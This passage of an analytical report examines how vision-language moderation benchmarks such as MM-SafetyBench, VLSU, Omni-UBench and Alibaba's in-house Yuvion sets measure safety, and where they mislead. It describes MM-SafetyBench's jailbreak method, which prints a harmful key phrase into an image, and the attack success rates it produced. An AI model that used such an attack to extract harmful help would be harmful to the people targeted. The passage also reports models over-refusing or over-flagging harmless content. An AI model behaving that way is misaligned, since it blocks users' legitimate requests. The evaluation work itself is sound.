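For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation is not clearly distinct from a test of general ability. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Such benchmarks make it easy to present general progress as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". WMDP is a special case because its score rises as the model gets more questions wrong, so a negative correlation is almost built in.

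A benchmark's subject is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with general ability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for questions whose text leaves the answer open and 0.77 for questions whose text supplies it. The latter mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate more strongly with ability than tests of behaviour do, but warn against assuming this without measuring it.

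A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general ability. If better models miss fewer disguised adverts, a platform that uses them is safer, whatever the reason. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer credits a safety method for a gain that a larger model would have produced anyway. The study is from 2024 and covers language models and image classifiers, so its figures can't be applied to current VLMs.

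The results in *Yuvion VL* allow a similar calculation for VLMs. Eight of the models in its general and safety tables have no special training in moderation: four versions of Qwen3-VL, and GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus. For these models, the correlation between the general average and the average of all 12 safety sets is 0.74. It is 0.71 for the four shopping sets but only 0.31 for the eight public safety sets. Recognising brands and products seems to depend more on general ability than judging harmful content does. One plausible reason is that each safety dataset has its own definition of harm, which a more capable model won't necessarily share. These figures are rough because there are only eight models, five of them from the Qwen family.

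The four Yuvion models have high safety scores and fairly low general scores, so adding them changes the correlation for all 12 sets from 0.74 to −0.23. A correlation across models therefore depends heavily on which models are included, and it can't show why any one model scored well.

Comparing each safety-trained model with its own base model answers that question better. Ren and colleagues note that researchers often ignore the norm of holding the model constant, but the Yuvion Team's results allow this comparison for the safety tier too. All four Yuvion models gained between 11 and 13 points on the safety average while their general averages fell. Moving from the 8B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL added more than 3 points to the general average but only 2 to the safety average. Greater general ability therefore can't explain the Yuvion models' gains. Familiarity with the test datasets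 might explain part of them, because the team trained on other items from several of the same datasets.

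## Public safety benchmarks: what they measure and what they miss

The safety average on which the Yuvion models gained 11 to 13 points combines tests that measure different things. Some of its eight public sets test whether a model can tell if a picture or post is harmful, some test whether it can tell if content breaks a written policy, and one originally tested whether a chat model would answer a harmful request. Alibaba's team changed most of these sets before using them, and two of the changed versions contain no safe items.

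### Recognising harmful content

Models tested on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset classify each meme as hateful or not. Three annotators rated each meme on a three-point scale, and Kiela and colleagues turned the ratings into a single label. Facebook then ran a competition on the dataset. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), half of the memes in the first development and test splits are hateful, 40% are harmless near-copies of hateful ones, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. A later test split has 2,000 memes, including near-copies designed to fool VisualBERT, an earlier model.

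Competitors had to submit a probability that each meme was hateful. *Vilio* (2020), one of the entries, describes the main measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. Because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the memes, a model that gave every hateful meme 0.4 and every harmless one 0.3 would have a perfect score, even though it would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

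MMHS150K contains about 150,000 tweets with pictures. Its labels distinguish between racist, sexist, homophobic, religious and other hate.

*HOD* (2023) presents an image dataset for detecting harmful objects in six categories: alcohol, blood, cigarettes, guns, insulting gestures and knives. It includes "hard cases", in which the object is difficult to recognise. Training on ordinary and hard images together improved detection in all six categories. The labels show what a picture contains, but not whether it breaks a rule, which can depend on where the picture appears. For example, a bottle of wine is normal on a restaurant's page but may be forbidden on a site for children.

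### Judging against a policy

LlavaGuard pairs each image with a written policy that the model has to apply, so the same picture could be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. A high score therefore depends on reading the policy as well as the picture. This resembles a moderator's job more closely than a test with a fixed idea of harm does.

ProGuard, which comes from work on guards for unfamiliar kinds of risk, pairs an image with a user's request. The question in the *Yuvion VL* prompt is whether the two violate mainland China's content safety standards, but the prompt doesn't list those standards. If the standards and ProGuard's labeling rules give different answers for an item, a model that answers the question correctly will be marked wrong.

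The scores on ProGuard are also erratic. The 32B reasoning model scored 95.4, up from its base model's 80.6, while the 32B instruct model scored 67.5, down from 84.7. The 8B instruct model, with similar training, reached 94.3. The larger instruct model seems unlikely to be so much worse than the smaller one at recognising harm. Perhaps it interpreted the question differently or had trouble with the yes-or-no format, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

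### Responding to harmful requests

*MM-SafetyBench* tests chat models rather than moderation models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it after noticing that LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM of the time, usually refused a harmful question accompanied by an unrelated photo but often answered when the photo matched the question. They suspected that a matching photo engages the part of the model that connects images to language, which developers had typically trained without any safety examples.

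They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote questions that OpenAI's usage policy would not allow it to answer, in 13 scenarios such as fraud, hate speech and financial advice. The team dropped duplicates and questions that GPT-4 answered precisely.
2. They extracted the key phrase from each of the remaining 1,680 questions, such as the name of a weapon.
3. They made three images for each key phrase: a picture from an image generator, the phrase printed in black on white, and the two combined.
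4. They replaced the phrase in the question with a reference to the image, so that the text might ask for steps to make "this product".

The benchmark contains 5,040 image-text pairs. Its main measure is attack success rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. In eight scenarios, an answer counts as unsafe if it contains harmful content. In two scenarios about politics, the model has to avoid expressing an opinion. The remaining three cover legal, financial and health advice, where a safe answer must state that the model isn't certified to give professional advice and warn of the risks.

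These differences matter a great deal for the average. The table groups the results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, with each scenario weighted equally.

| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Printed phrase | Picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with plainly harmful requests | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Five on politics or professional advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
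| All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

The phrase printed in the image made LLaVA-1.5 far more likely to help with plainly harmful requests. The images made little difference to questions about politics or requests for advice, because the model already answered nearly all of them. The overall rate of 72% combines a serious weakness with a tendency to answer tax questions without a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5 is long out of date, but a single MM-SafetyBench score still combines these two behaviors.

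Some weak models looked safe only because they misread the printed phrase or described the picture instead of answering. IDEFICS, for example, appeared safe largely because its answers were irrelevant. Liu and colleagues therefore added a refusal rate, the share of responses that begin by declining. None of the models they tested had both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate.

MM-SafetyBench tested a simple defence, an instruction to refuse unsafe questions. On a smaller version of the benchmark with 168 questions, the instruction reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from about 77% to 16%. The benchmark has no harmless questions, so it can't measure how many of those the instruction would also block. Palaskar and colleagues later adapted the instruction for their VLSU image-text pairs. Gemini 1.5 refused 62.4% of the borderline pairs with this instruction, compared with 10.4%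 with one that stressed helpfulness.

### What changes when a team adapts a set

The table shows how the Yuvion Team used these six sets. The two other public sets in the tier are UnsafeBench, which covers unsafe images, and EVADE-Bench, which covers evasive product listings. The team followed the official prompts for both.

| Set | Original task | Version in the Yuvion suite |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Give the probability that a meme is hateful | Answer "hateful" or "non-hateful" for the later test split |
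| MMHS150K | Identify the kind of hate in a tweet | Answer "safe" or "unsafe" for 1,000 tweets |
| HOD | Find harmful objects in a picture | Answer "safe" or "unsafe" for about 1,200 pictures |
| LlavaGuard | Judge an image under a policy | Answer "safe" or "unsafe" for the official test split |
| ProGuard | Judge an image and a request | Answer "yes" or "no" for a random 10% of items |
| MM-SafetyBench | Respond to a harmful request | Answer "safe" or "unsafe" for about 329 questions with their images |

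Uniform answers make it practical to run many models through many tests and remove the need for a second model as judge. But for Hateful Memes, a one-word answer gives no probability for calculating an AUROC, so the 32B instruct model's score of 79.8 can't be compared with the competition's results, even though both might appear as "Hateful Memes" in a table.

The prompt in the Yuvion suite also changes the definition of hate, giving a general one based on identity without the exceptions that Facebook's annotators applied. A model could have learned these exceptions from labelled examples, but with only the prompt it would have to guess them.

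Collapsing several classes into two, hateful and not hateful, hides errors where the model picks the wrong kind of hate. Suppose a model correctly names the kind of hate in 60 out of 100 hateful tweets, flags another 25 under the wrong kind, and misses 15. Its recall is 60% if the category has to be right and 85% if any hate label counts. The 85% figure is sufficient for a platform that removes all hateful posts, but less useful to one that sends racist and sexist posts to different teams or applies different penalties.

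MMHS150K is difficult even though it has only two possible answers. The eight general-purpose models in the comparison score between 50.9 and 60.3. The test sample is balanced by class, and if that means half safe and half unsafe, random guessing would score about 50. Disagreement about which tweets count as hateful is a more plausible reason for the low scores than an inability to understand the tweets, especially since the prompt only lists the categories with a few words of explanation.

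MM-SafetyBench changed most, because the model went from being the target of the attack to being the judge. A model that can't read the printed phrase looks safe in the original, but in the adapted version it will probably miss the harm and lose marks, unless it flags the item for some other reason. The new version is therefore a better test of perception, but it no longer measures whether the model would help with a harmful request. A model can call a prompt unsafe and still answer it, so a 100% detection rate doesn't imply a 0% attack success rate.

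### Tests with no safe items

The adapted HOD test contains only unsafe images, about 1,200 in total, with 200 from each of six harmful categories. A classifier that answers "unsafe" every time would therefore score 100%.

*Yuvion VL* doesn't specify the metric for HOD, though it gives macro F1 as the main one for classification tasks. The table can't be showing macro F1 over both classes, because HOD has only unsafe items. A single wrong answer of "safe" would give the safe class an F1 of zero and keep the average below 50, yet the 32B instruct model scores 98.9. The metric must be accuracy, detection rate or F1 on the unsafe class. On this test, all three rise whenever the model flags more pictures, and false alarms can't lower them because there are no safe pictures to flag.

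HOD also probably understates some strong models' abilities. Models must report whether an image contains harmful, unsafe or inappropriate content, but the prompt doesn't mention alcohol or cigarettes. Each category makes up a sixth of the test, so a model that flagged only guns and insulting gestures would have a detection rate of 33%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus both score about 32, and Opus 4.6 scores 14. Results by category would show whether these models failed to recognize the objects or recognized them but classified something like a glass of beer as harmless.

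MM-SafetyBench has the same flaw. Liu and colleagues collected only questions that a model should decline or answer with a warning, and Palaskar and colleagues list the whole set as unsafe, but not every question is plainly harmful. The five scenarios on politics and professional advice contain 708 of the 1,680 questions, or 42%, and Liu and colleagues describe the key phrases on legal, financial and health matters as typically not harmful. Such questions were a reasonable way to test whether a model adds a disclaimer, as in the original benchmark, but when the model acts as the judge, the expected answer is that the question itself is "unsafe".

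Someone who flagged every plainly harmful question and passed all 708 others would score 58%. The four large commercial models in the Yuvion comparison score close to that, between 57.1 and 63.5, which suggests that many of their "misses" are ordinary questions about law, money or health. Only results by scenario could confirm this. Three of the four Yuvion models score 100.0, so they must have flagged these questions too. Whether a moderation system should flag them depends on the platform's policy.

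Results from VLSU show how misleading a one-class test can be. Palaskar and colleagues ran 17 models as classifiers on both MM-SafetyBench and VLSU, where 67% of the pairs are safe or borderline. The last two columns show the detection and false-positive rates on VLSU, calculated from the models' accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench accuracy | VLSU accuracy | VLSU detection rate | VLSU safe or borderline pairs flagged |
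|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 95.7% | 40.8% | 97% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 48.8% | 92% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5V | 90.5% | 56.0% | 96% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 81.6% | 82% | 19% |
| o1 | 49.1% | 83.0% | 62% | 7% |

GLM-4.1V leads on MM-SafetyBench but comes last on VLSU, where it is only 8 points more accurate than a model that flags everything. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is −0.64, so models that do well on MM-SafetyBench, which contains only unsafe items, tend to do badly on VLSU, which also includes safe ones. Counting borderline pairs as safe lowers a strict model's accuracy on VLSU, but GLM-4.1V flags so many pairs that it must also be flagging most of the clearly safe ones.

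The Yuvion models also improved on sets that do contain harmless items. The 32B instruct model scores 79.8 on Hateful Memes, compared with 71.5 for its base model, and 67.6 on MMHS150K, compared with 52.5. A model that flagged everything could not achieve this, so the perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench don't come from indiscriminate flagging. They might still come from recognising the wording of the questions, because every question in MM-SafetyBench refers to its image in one of a few stock phrases. A model trained on other questions from the set could learn to treat those phrases as a sign of danger.

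### Harmless images with suspicious wording

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this habit. The benchmark, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, combines more than 183,000 items from 37 existing sources and covers text, images, audio and video. One part pairs the stock phrases from MM-SafetyBench and similar attack sets with random pictures from MME, a general benchmark. These requests are odd but harmless, so a classifier should pass all of them.

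| Model | MM-SafetyBench pairs flagged | Harmless pictures with similar wording flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, fine-tuned | 100% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned | 92% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, before fine-tuning | 65% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 35% | 3% |

MultiGuard and the fine-tuned Phi model flagged every MM-SafetyBench pair, but they also flagged more than four fifths of the harmless lookalikes. When the harmless pictures were paired with MME's own questions, the share that each model flagged rounded to 0%. Testing on ordinary safe items therefore didn't reveal that the models wrongly flag lookalikes, and the Yuvion models could have the same problem despite their good results on memes and tweets. The Yuvion Team could easily check by running their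 models on the same lookalikes.

The two rows for Qwen3-Omni-30B show the model before and after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it as a guard on other items from their collection. Its detection rate on MM-SafetyBench rose by 27 points, and its false alarm rate on the safe lookalikes rose by 22. Some of the gain in detection is probably real, but if the test had included no safe items, all of it would have looked like an improvement from training.

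These false-positive rates show what the model reacts to, but they don't predict how often a guard would wrongly flag requests from ordinary users, who rarely ask for the steps to perform "this activity" alongside a random photo. Another part of the benchmark replaces the content with empty input, such as a blank picture or a silent recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general model with three billion parameters, flagged 99% of the items with a blank picture and 100% of those with silence.

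The 3B model's safety score of 80.3 is respectable on its own, but *Omni-UBench* also reports utility and reliability. Utility, the share of ordinary harmless requests that a model lets through, is 34.5. Reliability, which is 100 minus the false-positive rate, is 11.7 on suspicious wording and 12.8 on empty content. The overall score is the geometric mean of safety, utility and reliability (the cube root of their product), which comes to 32.3, while a plain average would be about 42. A geometric mean makes it hard for a good result to offset a very poor one. This suits a guard model, which would be unusable if it blocked most requests.

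Larger general models do well on this overall score without special training. MiMo-V2.5, which has 311 billion parameters, leads with 91.9, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 87.6. The best dedicated guard, OmniGuard-7B, scores 86.0. Size seems to help mainly by reducing false alarms. Among the Qwen models without special training, the 3B version has the highest safety scores, but reliability rises from about 12 at 3 billion parameters to 72 at 7 billion and 89 at 30 billion. The largest model also belongs to a newer generation, so size isn't the only difference. OmniGuard's result is still impressive for a model less than a fortieth the size of MiMo-V2.5, and a company that has to check every message may well prefer it.

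Wang and colleagues also report accuracy by type of risk for four of the best models. Their average accuracy is around 90% for clearly unsafe content such as illegal activity and fraud, but 73% for unlicensed professional advice and 55% for other sensitive topics, including politics. This is consistent with the suspicion that many of the commercial models' misses on MM-SafetyBench are in its five milder scenarios.

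### Harm that depends on both image and text

Printed phrases and harmful objects are visible in the image alone. VLSU also covers image-text pairs in which each part is safe by itself but the combination is unsafe. On these pairs, accuracy fell from about 90% to between 20% and 55%.

The estimate for those pairs probably rests on few items, perhaps only about 42. The published agreement figures for this pattern cover 126 pairs of ratings, and three raters produce three pairs per item. With so few items, a model's measured accuracy could be off by 15 points in either direction. The drop from 90% is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of models within the 20–55% range may not be reliable.

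SIUO, a different benchmark, supports the main finding. It has 167 pairs of a safe image and a safe text that are unsafe together. The 15 models and guards tested in *Omni-UBench* caught 39% of these pairs on average. OmniGuard-7B, which rarely flagged harmless inputs for suspicious wording, caught 8%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught the most, 73%, but it flagged a similar share of the harmless lookalikes, so it may have caught some pairs only because it flags many inputs, harmful or not.

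To find the source of the difficulty, Palaskar and colleagues compared models' verdicts on image-text pairs with their verdicts on the text alone and the image alone. When models classified a pair correctly, their verdict usually matched the one on the text alone, but this agreement largely disappeared when they got the pair wrong. Agreement with the verdict on the image alone was modest in both cases, which suggests that models rely more on the text and make too little use of the image.

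Asking models to examine the image, then the text, then the two together helped only the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 over the three grades rose from 45.8% to 54.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 42.3% to 51.4%. The score of Gemini 2.5, the best of the five models tested, fell slightly from 65.3% to 64.3%. All five remained far behind the human annotators. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but the Yuvion suite doesn't include VLSU, so its results don't show whether its models have.

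Models also often made the opposite error, marking a pair as unsafe because one part of it was, even when the pair as a whole was safe or borderline. An example of such a pair is a picture of a historical atrocity with a question about when it happened. A moderator that makes this error will remove history lessons as well as propaganda.

### Over-refusal and language

For a chat model, the equivalent of over-blocking is over-refusal. MOSSBench tests it with 300 harmless requests whose images contain something that looks dangerous. VLSU tests it with safe and borderline pairs, and the results show that a prompt alone is an unreliable remedy. Instructing Gemini 1.5 to be helpful reduced its refusals of safe pairs from 34.7% to 4.6%. In the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL, the same change raised refusals of safe pairs from 12.9% to 22.7% and lowered refusals of unsafe pairs from 71.2% to 57.5%.

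Most of this evidence concerns English, including all the text in VLSU and the printed phrases in MM-SafetyBench. These tests reveal little about how models handle puns, sound-alike characters or coded expressions in Chinese, which matter a lot to Alibaba. In the Yuvion Team's own text-only tests of whether models can apply revised moderation rules, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 82.6 in English and 57.3 in Chinese, although its developer is Chinese. The two tests may differ in more than language, but the 25-point gap is a good reason not to assume that English scores carry over to Chinese.

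## In-house business benchmarks: what they add and what outsiders cannot check

Public safety sets cover few of the violations that moderators at a marketplace or a social network handle daily. *Yuvion VL* includes a case study of a hidden GPS tracker on sale as a "5G card". Zhang and colleagues describe a poster for electrolyte water with "yyKhxa" handwritten among the printed ingredients. Hello Group's model treats such strings as account codes that lure users to another app, a violation the company calls off-platform diversion. A general definition of harm covers neither case, so companies build tests from their own posts, listings and rules.

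### From moderation log to test item

Alibaba's team took the cases for its business benchmark from internal logs, while Zhang and colleagues built their disguised-text set by imitating the tricks that violators use. A log mostly records what the platform noticed, so if a team samples only posts that a filter flagged or a user reported, the test will lack the violations that neither caught. Neither team describes how it chose its items.

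The labels come from staff who apply the company's policy. Hello Group's advertising rule, for example, covers items whose main content is commercial promotion, recruitment, a sale or marketing. It excludes items where such material is only in the background, so a selfie in front of a shop sign should pass. Another platform could reasonably decide otherwise. A model's score on such a set therefore measures how often it agrees with one company's reviewers. Neither team reports how often those reviewers agreed with each other.

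Business labels also contain mistakes. When Alibaba's team prepared training data, it had two models write explanations leading to the recorded answer. If both models reached a different answer, a person reviewed the label, because such cases were usually mislabeled or ambiguous. The team describes this check for the training data but not for the test sets.

An in-house benchmark copies the format of the system in which the model will work. An item might include a photo, a title, other listing fields and the relevant policy, and the model might have to return a decision and a category in fixed fields. A program then compares those fields with the reviewer's answer, so a model that recognises the violation but fills in the wrong field may get no credit. This scoring is reasonable for a company that needs output its software can read, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of understanding.

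### One task from each of Alibaba's six groups

The table gives one example from each group of in-house tests in *Yuvion VL*. The scores are for 32B instruct models and GPT-5.4, but for AI-generated images the team don't specify which 32B versions they used.

| Group | Example task | Qwen3-VL | Yuvion VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about pornography risks | 79.3 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
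| Perception | Identifying sensitive flags | 88.4 | 98.3 | 50.5 |
| AI-generated images | Telling generated pictures from real ones | 60.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| Changing policy | Applying a revised rule to a Chinese image-text item | 58.6 | 48.3 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial content | Recognising risks expressed through metaphor | 79.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| Complete jobs | "Security audit tasks" | 39.2 | 97.4 | 74.2 |

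The flag test reveals a gap that would be hard to find with public safety sets. GPT-5.4 identified only about half of the flags, although it scores close to or above Qwen3-VL on most general tests. Qwen3.5-Plus, a general model from Alibaba, scored 95.6, so a model can do well without moderation training. It may just need more exposure to the symbols that matter in China.

The "security audit" result is much harder to interpret. Safety training raised the score by 58 points, which accounts for about a third of the 32B instruct model's average gain over its base model on the 21 sets in the main table. The model may have learned to spot violations that Qwen3-VL missed. It may also have learned Alibaba's category names or the expected answer format, both of which a buyer could give Qwen3-VL in a longer prompt. The prompt, a few sample answers and a count of unreadable outputs would help tell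 these explanations apart, but the team published none.

GPT-5.4 beats the developer's own 32B instruct model on five of the 21 in-house test sets, including one on explaining which risk an item poses, where it leads by 98.6 to 85.4. These losses make it less likely that the developer kept only the tests its model would win. Some other rivals score near zero, but refusals or unreadable answers could produce those scores.

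### What Hello Group's recall figures leave out

Xuanwu's lead over InternVL 3.5 2B is less than 4 points on general image tests but 46 points on Hello Group's seven moderation tasks.

| Category | Items | InternVL 3.5 2B recall | Xuanwu recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 973 | 88.39% | 99.38% |
| High-risk | 845 | 7.93% | 97.99% |
| Illegal | 872 | 12.93% | 92.19% |
| Pornography | 802 | 61.80% | 97.15% |
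| Vulgar | 907 | 25.72% | 79.08% |
| Other violations | 589 | 47.50% | 94.89% |
| Normal | 893 | 91.60% | 99.95% |
| Plain average | 5,881 | 47.98% | 94.38% |

The breakdown by category is useful to a moderation team. Xuanwu misses about a fifth of vulgar items, perhaps because vulgarity is more subjective than the other categories. InternVL does fairly well on adverts but catches only 8% of "high-risk" items, a label that is hard to interpret without the company's definition.

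But all seven figures measure recall, so a program that answered "yes" to every question would score higher than Xuanwu. The near-perfect result for normal items doesn't rule out over-blocking, because each category has its own question, and a model can answer "yes" for the same post when asked if it is normal and when asked if it is vulgar. To rule out over-blocking, Zhang and colleagues would have to report how often Xuanwu answers "yes" to each of the six violation questions when the post is normal.

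On a real platform, where most posts are harmless, even a low false-positive rate matters. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 break the rules and a model catches 94 of them:

- With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10 harmless posts, and 90% of its flags are correct.
- With a rate of 1%, it flags 99 harmless posts, and about half of its flags are correct.
- With a rate of 5%, it flags 495 harmless posts, and only 16% of its flags are correct.

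All three models would have the same recall. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.08%, but it comes from an experiment on the disguised-text set. They don't define what counted as a false positive in that experiment or mention any harmless images when describing the set. The rate therefore can't be paired with the 94.38%.

Outsiders also can't explain the 99.95% recall in the table. With 893 normal items, one miss would give 99.89% and no misses would give 100%, so 99.95% can't be the plain recall from one run. It could be an average over several runs, or the number of items could differ from the published count. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison, but with a public test anyone could resolve it by running the model.

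Xuanwu scores 82.82% on disguised text, compared with 76.72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Watermarked images account for about three quarters of that lead. Xuanwu reads 93% of the forbidden characters in those images and Gemini reads 64%. Without them, Xuanwu would score 81.0% overall and Gemini 79.1%. Gemini is slightly ahead on handwriting, long images and small text.

Hello Group trained Xuanwu on 50,000 synthetic images, most of them made by distorting text with watermarks, and later used 810,000 examples of spam and disguised text for reinforcement learning. Recall on watermarked images rose from 66% before this later stage to 93% after it. That gain is useful to a company that receives many such images. It does not suggest that Xuanwu, a two-billion-parameter model, is better than Gemini at reading text in general, and Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming this.

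During reinforcement learning, Xuanwu lost reward both for characters it missed and for characters it invented. The published test score is character recall, which counts only the characters it found, so a model could raise its score by guessing freely. Reporting the number of invented characters as well would fix this.

### When the company changes its rules

Moderation rules change often, and retraining a model for every change would be slow and expensive. Alibaba's team has four in-house test sets that put revised rules in the prompt, and the 32B models' results on them are among the most informative in *Yuvion VL*.

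| Revised-rule test | Qwen3-VL instruct | Yuvion instruct | Qwen3-VL reasoning | Yuvion reasoning | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, image and text | 58.6 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| English, image and text | 57.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 62.9 |
| Chinese, text only | 77.6 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 90.8 | 77.3 |
| English, text only | 70.8 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 75.8 |

Safety training made the instruct model much better at following revised rules for text, but worse when the item included an image. On Chinese image-text items, it scored 10 points below its base model and 19 points below GPT-5.4. The 8B instruct model also got worse on both image-text sets, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. An average over all four sets would hide the decline because the gains on text are larger than the losses on images.

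The team describes the Chinese image-text set as one of the "general perception tasks" on which GPT-5.4 does well. Weak perception seems an incomplete explanation, because the Yuvion reasoning model scored 62.5 on the same set, higher than its base model. Perhaps the instruct model learned to link certain kinds of images directly with a verdict, while the reasoning model has to work through the rule before it answers. If so, a platform that often changes its image rules should use the reasoning version, even though writing out the reasoning takes longer.

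The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the team don't give the number of items, the possible answers or the metric for each set. If the questions have two equally common answers, a score of 48.3 is no better than guessing. It is also unclear how much the images matter. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, scored 63.4 on the Chinese image-text set despite scoring 5.1 on reading text in pictures and 42.1 on flags, so perhaps many of the set's items can be answered from the text alone.

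### Published tests of changing rules

Public tests can also measure whether a model follows a new policy, and they show more clearly how safety training goes wrong. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, which pairs unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set with safe copies made by an image generator. One edit, for example, turns a weapon into a camera and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The benchmark has few pictures, but each can have up to five labels, because human annotators judged every picture under five policies. The most permissive policy allows all the pictures. Another treats sexually suggestive content as safe but bans the disclosure of private information, and the strictest bans even a kiss.

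Training on one policy can leave a model unable to follow another. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on labels from the most permissive policy, it scored 100% under that policy and zero under the other four, because it had learned to call everything safe. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model trained on LlavaGuard's data, is a less extreme example. It scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test and 32.8 on SafeEditBench, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 57.1 and 48.7 on the same two tests.

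Piao and colleagues trained their own model, SafeGuard-VL, with reinforcement learning on the same data QwenGuard had used. It scored 71.8 on LlavaGuard's test and 45.6 on SafeEditBench. The SafeEditBench score is far better than QwenGuard's on changing policies, but still 3 points below that of the general model, which had no such training. Only a version trained on edited picture pairs beat the general model, scoring 49.4. With so few pictures, a lead of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

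Because SafeEditBench's details are published, readers can find inconsistencies that they couldn't find in a secret test. Piao and colleagues give its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs (124 images) in another. Under the most permissive policy, the scores are plain accuracies, and all of them correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 118. The overall scores also differ from the simple averages of the five policy scores, which are 49.3 for the general model, 46.9 for SafeGuard-VL and 50.4 for the version trained on edited pairs. The models rank in the same order either way, and others can look for the cause of the difference because the team released its code and data.

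*SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a larger test from Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. It has 2,000 items in four equal groups:

- An item breaks a standard rule. The prompt leaves out that rule but includes a new one that the item also breaks, so the answer is "unsafe".
- An item breaks a standard rule, and the prompt includes no rule against it, so the answer is "safe".
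- An item is safe under the standard rules but breaks a new rule in the prompt, so the answer is "unsafe".
- An item breaks neither a standard rule nor a new one, so the answer is "safe".

Every prompt also includes rules that don't apply, to test whether they distract the model. The design penalizes a model that ignores the prompt and applies the standard policy from memory. Such a model would get exactly two groups right and score 50%, the same as a model that always answers "safe".

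In SingGuard's evaluation under changing policies, average accuracy was 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.7415 for the version of SingGuard that checks each rule in writing. If the average is over the four groups, Qwen3-VL scored 15 points higher than a model that ignores the prompt would, and SingGuard scored 24 points higher. SingGuard still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Its training also included many examples with added, removed and rewritten rules, built in much the same way as the test, so its accuracy could be lower on rules written by a company's own staff.

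SafeEditBench and SingGuard's test complement Alibaba's in-house sets. The first two use partly artificial policies, some deliberately odd, but readers can tell from their published designs what a wrong answer means. Alibaba's sets are meant to reflect actual changes in the company's review standards, but readers see only the final score.

### Public or in-house

The best reason to build a test in-house is realism. Public sets rarely include a company's policy, the fields in its listings or the tricks its users try. Some jobs also take several steps. In an example from *Yuvion LLM*, deciding whether a listing infringes a trademark may require following a decision procedure, running an image-detection tool and combining the evidence. A public test that asks for a "safe" or "unsafe" label measures little of that work.

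A test made of real posts can still have an unrealistic mix of them. Only 15% of the items in Hello Group's moderation set are normal, while most posts on a social network are presumably harmless. The set works well for measuring recall in rare categories, but a platform would need a separate random sample of its posts to estimate how many wrong flags its staff would see. A test that fits Hello Group closely may also be a poor guide for a children's game or a bank.

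A company can also keep its own test up to date. Hello Group samples new data daily and raises an alarm when a new trick causes errors, so it could add that trick to a test within days. Public sets change much more slowly, and developers in 2026 still report results on Hateful Memes, a set from 2020. But if a test changes often, scores from different months may not be comparable. A company can solve this by keeping old versions and running each new model on all of them. Neither Alibaba's team nor Zhang and colleagues give a version or date for their business sets.

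A published test could teach violators which disguises work. Secrecy also helps keep test items out of other developers' training data, and Zhang and colleagues withhold their original prompts partly to avoid exposing sensitive material. The protection is incomplete because Alibaba's team ran commercial models through their official APIs, which sent the test items to the companies that operate those models. Whether those companies could keep or use the items depends on their terms.

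Keeping the business benchmarks private also hides their errors. Readers can tell that Alibaba's version of HOD contains only unsafe pictures because the team described how they sampled a public dataset. If one of the business sets had the same flaw, its published score would look just as good, and nobody outside the company could find out why.

Some material can't be included in a public test. Sexual images of children are illegal to share in most countries, so a platform that has to detect them can't publish examples for other researchers. Privacy is also an obstacle, because moderation logs contain users' faces, messages and account details. Alibaba's team keep their sensitive data in isolated storage with strict access control and do not release it. Public benchmarks can use milder, synthetic or edited images instead, but a model's results on those may not carry over to the real material.

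These limits prevent a company from publishing the images, but it could still give the number of items, the share that are safe, the metric, the agreement between reviewers and the counts of each type of error. Zhang and colleagues give the size of each category and the definition of an advert, which makes their results easier to interpret than Alibaba's. In its appendix, *Yuvion VL* promises the full names and "indicators" of the in-house sets, but the table contains only names and scores.

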